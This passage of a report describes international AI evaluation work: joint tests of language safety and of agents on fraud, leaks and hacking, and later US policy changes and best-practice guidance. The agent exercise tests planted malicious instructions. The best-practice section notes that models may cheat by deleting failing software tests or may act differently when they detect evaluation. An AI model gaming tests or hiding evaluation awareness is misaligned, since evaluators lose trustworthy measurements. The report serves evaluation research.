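
The human judgements also had problems. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The published results come from a single run per language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar results. Translation could also change what a prompt tested. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese replies under Canadian law, found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, writing clearer rules for borderline cases and running every test several times.

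### The third exercise: AI agents

In July 2025, the members published a test of agents that worked through tasks in steps, using tools such as a file reader or a payment system. Every member except the US took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

Singapore led the first strand. Two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that no real money or data could move. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but the agent came across a malicious instruction in the material it read or had to identify a risk the user had not mentioned. Average pass rates were about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other.

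These rates are hard to read as measures of safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and in some cases if it could not use the tools. In Farsi, however, the Canadian team found that agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it, which could look like caution. The team expected agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate pass rate for each kind of task and recording the agent's steps as well as the outcome.

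AI judges did worse here than in the second exercise. One disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% of cases on average and the other in about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They were more lenient than the annotators in most languages but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. The models and tasks had changed since February, so the comparison is rough.

The UK led the hacking strand, whose method is the closest to the pilot's. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on 119 practice challenges, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. Changing the prompt had no significant effect on success, unlike in the SQuAD2.0 test, but the teams had time to try only two alternative prompts. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

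The token limit mattered much less than it did on GSM8K. One model, "Model E", reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder challenges, but doubling the limit brought almost no extra successes because the model had mostly been repeating itself. The teams suggest finding the point where extra tokens stop helping and setting the limit above it.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened the performance of only one of the two models. The detailed results show that this was Model E, but the key findings list Model F, probably by mistake.

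The teams also found faults in the challenges. One prompt gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The models could often have found another way to solve these challenges, so these failures were not all due to the environment. Seah and colleagues advise testers to check that each task is solvable and to consider leaving out tasks where the environment repeatedly causes problems.

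## The Network after the change of US administration

### Paris and the renamed institutes

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Congress had not passed a law establishing the US AISI, so the institute's future depended on the new administration.

The institute's staff did not attend the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff*, Vice President JD Vance led the US delegation, which included two officials from the White House science office. The administration had cancelled plans to send staff from the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, including representatives of the institute. Reuters cited two people close to the planning and a third source, and neither department had responded by the time the story ran. Missing the summit, which involved about 100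 countries, did not mean that the institute had left the Network. However, the members also published the first results of their second joint exercise that month, and the US was not among the participants.

The two oldest institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes its remit as that of a security research body. In June, the US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to write guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes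 Consensus Areas* (2026). The US AISI had also tested models and written voluntary guidance, so these instructions seem to have changed its stated purpose more than its daily work.

### When the US took part

| Date | Network activity | US role |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | First joint test | one of the three institutes that ran it |
| November 2024 | San Francisco meeting | host and chair |
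| February–June 2025 | Second joint exercise | not a participant |
| July 2025 | Third joint exercise | not a participant |
| July 2025 | Research agenda on synthetic content | not a supporter |
| July 2025 | Vancouver meeting | present |
| December 2025 | San Diego meeting | host |
| February 2026 | Areas of consensus on evaluation | contributed |
| July 2026 | Seoul meeting | unclear |
| July 2026 | First best-practice document | a named member; the document builds on NIST's draft guidance |

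The US stayed in the Network throughout, but it took no part in the joint work for most of 2025. For example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the US among the nine members represented at the Vancouver meeting, but the US is not among the nine supporters named in the Network's synthetic-content agenda. Kenya is named as a supporter but isn't listed at the meeting.

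It is not clear why the US stayed out. Lutnick's charge to CAISI a month earlier did not include synthetic content, which may explain the missing signature. It does not explain the US absence from the third exercise, half of which tested how well AI agents could hack. That was about as close as the Network's work came to "the security of AI systems". The timing may have mattered more, since members prepared both exercises while the US institute was waiting to learn what the new administration wanted from it.

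### A new name and a coordinator

The members met again in the first week of December 2025, when CAISI hosted them in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as Network Coordinator.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus that reflects the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The government argues mainly on economic grounds that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, that trust depends on good measurement, and that adoption brings jobs and growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the Network's mission was to "make trust the foundation of progress".

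Two months later, CAISI gave different reasons for taking part. It said it wanted technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. NIST also wrote that CAISI had founded the Network in November 2024, seven months before it had that name, and counted the EU as one of "ten countries". NIST did not mention the Network's old name or use the word "safety" anywhere in the announcement.

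These reasons are compatible, because a government can want reliable tests to build trust, support exports or influence other countries' rules. That may be why the new name suited both governments. They can agree that a test should report its margin of error without agreeing on which dangers matter most.

Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, used a draft document to report the change for MLex, a regulatory news service, the day before the British announcement. The headline presents the renaming as the latest of several. The names alone are weak evidence of a retreat from safety. Canada, Singapore and Australia still called their own bodies AI safety institutes in 2026, and the Network had been a technical forum without powers from the start. The Network's later programme is better evidence, and it shows some narrowing.

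Neither the British announcement nor CAISI's mentions the US chairmanship, so they leave unclear whether it ended in San Diego or had already lapsed. The British government also did not define the coordinator's powers. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* refers to the "role as Network Coordinator in 2026", which could mean the job lasts one year. It gives the coordinator one definite task, which is to lead the writing of more detailed guidance.

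The UK was already doing much of this, so the new title probably recognised an existing arrangement. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published three weeks before the change, described UK AISI as the only well-resourced institute and as a leader or co-leader of many of the Network's activities.

### Eight points of consensus

The members published the results of the San Diego talks on 12 February 2026, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They had reached consensus in eight areas:

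1. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
2. They should report their methods and choices fully enough for others to repeat the work.
3. They should estimate performance realistically. Depending on the purpose, this means the best a model can do or what it does in ordinary use.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
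5. They should describe each evaluation separately in their reports.
6. They should make the main findings understandable to people who are not specialists.
7. They should give uncertainty estimates and design tests whose results will hold outside the test.
8. They should consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures.

The list is mainly interesting as a record of what the members had learned, since few evaluators would object to any of its points. The third point reflects the different prompts used on SQuAD2.0, the fourth reflects Singapore's mistake on GSM8K, and the eighth reflects the second exercise, which was on languages. The US had missed that exercise but joined the consensus on languages.

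The five open questions show more about where the members disagreed or were unsure. One is whether evaluations should use a risk model, a theory of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. Suppose an AI model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about viruses. A risk model would connect that score to possible harm by setting out who might misuse such answers, what else that person would need, and which of the questions test the hardest step. Some participants replied that evaluations do not always measure risk, such as when someone runs a public benchmark to compare models.

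This is a fair point about benchmarks, but it is a step back from November 2024, when the members asked assessors, in the joint statement on risk assessment, to connect test results to real harm. Fifteen months later, they treated the theory that makes this connection as optional. They have not formally withdrawn anything, since the earlier text is about assessing risks and the later one is about evaluation in general.

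The other questions are more practical. What should evaluators do first when money, time and staff are limited? How much can they publish without helping someone copy a dangerous capability? How flexible should a template for evaluation reports be? How should they test a whole AI system, including the software and tools around the model? The members agreed that evaluators should test whole systems, but not on how to do it.

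They planned to continue at the India AI Impact Summit the following week, where they would compare lessons, try their approaches on real uses of AI and agree on priorities. It is unclear how much of this they did. UK AISI's account of the Network's work in July mentions the February text but not a meeting in India.

### The first best-practice document

In July 2026, the members met in Seoul alongside another large machine learning conference, with companies and civil society groups present. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the meeting coincided with the completion of the Network's first best-practice document. The document is intended for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. Australia contributed through its own AI Safety Institute, which did not exist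 when the Network first met, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

The document covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another model marks the answers. Much of it concerns capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a test measures the intended ability. An evaluator who tries many prompts may end up with one that happens to suit the particular questions in the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores with two to five questions, tunes the prompts on 70 to 80% of the questions, and keeps the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score.

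Splitting the benchmark this way makes the final score less precise. If a model gets 80% of a 200-question benchmark right, and the evaluator uses 4 questions to explore, 146 to tune and 50 for the final score, the standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 5.7 points. It would be 2.8 points if all 200 questions were used for the score. The split removes a bias, but the doubled random error may leave an evaluator unable to tell two similar models apart. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and note that a very large benchmark does not need such a large tuning set. It makes sense to treat the percentages as flexible for small benchmarks too.

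The members also settled, at least on paper, the question that SQuAD2.0 had raised. They agreed that every model in a comparison should be scored the same way, but that the prompts can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly on one model shows little about its abilities. Where a model does the marking, evaluators should check its judgements against those of people on a representative sample. The members had good reason to ask for this after the disagreements in their own exercises, but they did not say how much disagreement would be acceptable.

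Some of the advice deals with problems that played little part in the 2024 pilot. A model may cheat, for example by looking up the answers online or deleting a software test that it cannot pass. It may also behave differently if the prompt suggests that it is being evaluated, and the members warn that a model can detect this without writing that it has. The company that hosts a model can affect the results too. Hosts sometimes store a model's numbers at lower precision to save money, and the same model may have materially different abilities on two hosts. The members advise evaluators to record which host they used and to investigate if their scores are far from the developer's.

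American influence on the document is plain. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which NIST had opened for public comment until 31 March 2026. The Network took its three design principles (comparability, validity outside the test and control of costs) from the NIST draft, and its document refers readers to that draft for detail at nearly every stage. The document links to the first public draft, so later changes by NIST could make the two texts inconsistent. It also cites a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on how to analyse test logs, which shows that the two institutes were still doing technical work together.

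The document also draws on a Singaporean starter kit for testing applications and several British papers on elicitation. A footnote cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A company testing its models under the code could therefore use the Network's non-binding advice to help meet that requirement.

Members wrote separately on three of the questions left open in February. Singapore discussed how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as data sets on weapons or cyberattacks and methods of bypassing safeguards. France advised evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. According to Innovation,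 Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the EU AI Office's safety unit also wrote for the series.

The Network's own document still describes the choice of priorities as an open question, and the French advice is a useful partial answer to it. The advice also brings back some of what the 2024 statement called actionable assessment.

### What remained of the 2024 programme

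Of the three topics of the San Francisco meeting (synthetic content, model testing and risk assessment), only testing clearly continued. The members' main publications in 2026 were about how to evaluate models, and contained no results from a fourth joint exercise. Shifting from exercises to guidance could be a natural next step, because the exercises had produced enough mistakes and disagreements to write guidance about. But they also found faults that nobody writing guidelines would have predicted, such as a wrong file name in a prompt, and the Network would lose a way to find such faults if it stopped running them.

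The Network's joint work on synthetic content seems to have ended with the July 2025 agenda. Neither the consensus areas nor the best-practice document covers the subject.

The Network has kept parts of its earlier work on risk assessment. Its consensus on evaluation now includes transparency and reproducibility, two of the six aspects of risk assessment that members agreed on in 2024, and its advice on validity covers some of what they had called comprehensive assessment. The best-practice document does not cover thresholds or risk tolerance. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, for which the mission statement had proposed a shared approach.

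It also gives no guidance on several kinds of test that bear most directly on danger: attacking a model's safeguards, measuring how a model is inclined to behave, and checking whether a model gives people more help with a harmful task than an internet search would. The members say they may cover these areas later. They chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, which is reasonable for a first document.

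AI agents are also outside its scope, although many of the same practices apply to them. After Seoul, the members intend to agree on further best practices, with particular attention to what agents can do. They can start with material from their own third exercise.

### Britain, Washington and Canada in the autumn of 2026

The coordinator's position depends on companies' willingness to share unreleased models, and it became less secure soon after the Seoul meeting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing press reports, write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The dispute showed that the US government could interrupt the work of the Network's best-resourced institute with a request to a few companies. It did not concern the Network itself, whose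 guidance covers existing tests that evaluators can run on models already on the market.

Members also kept up direct ties with one another. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 agreement between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists regular exchanges on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges. Much of this overlaps with the Network's mission statement, but the two governments did not mention the Network. They plan to send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the US, Australia and New Zealand, to which most of the Network's members do not belong.
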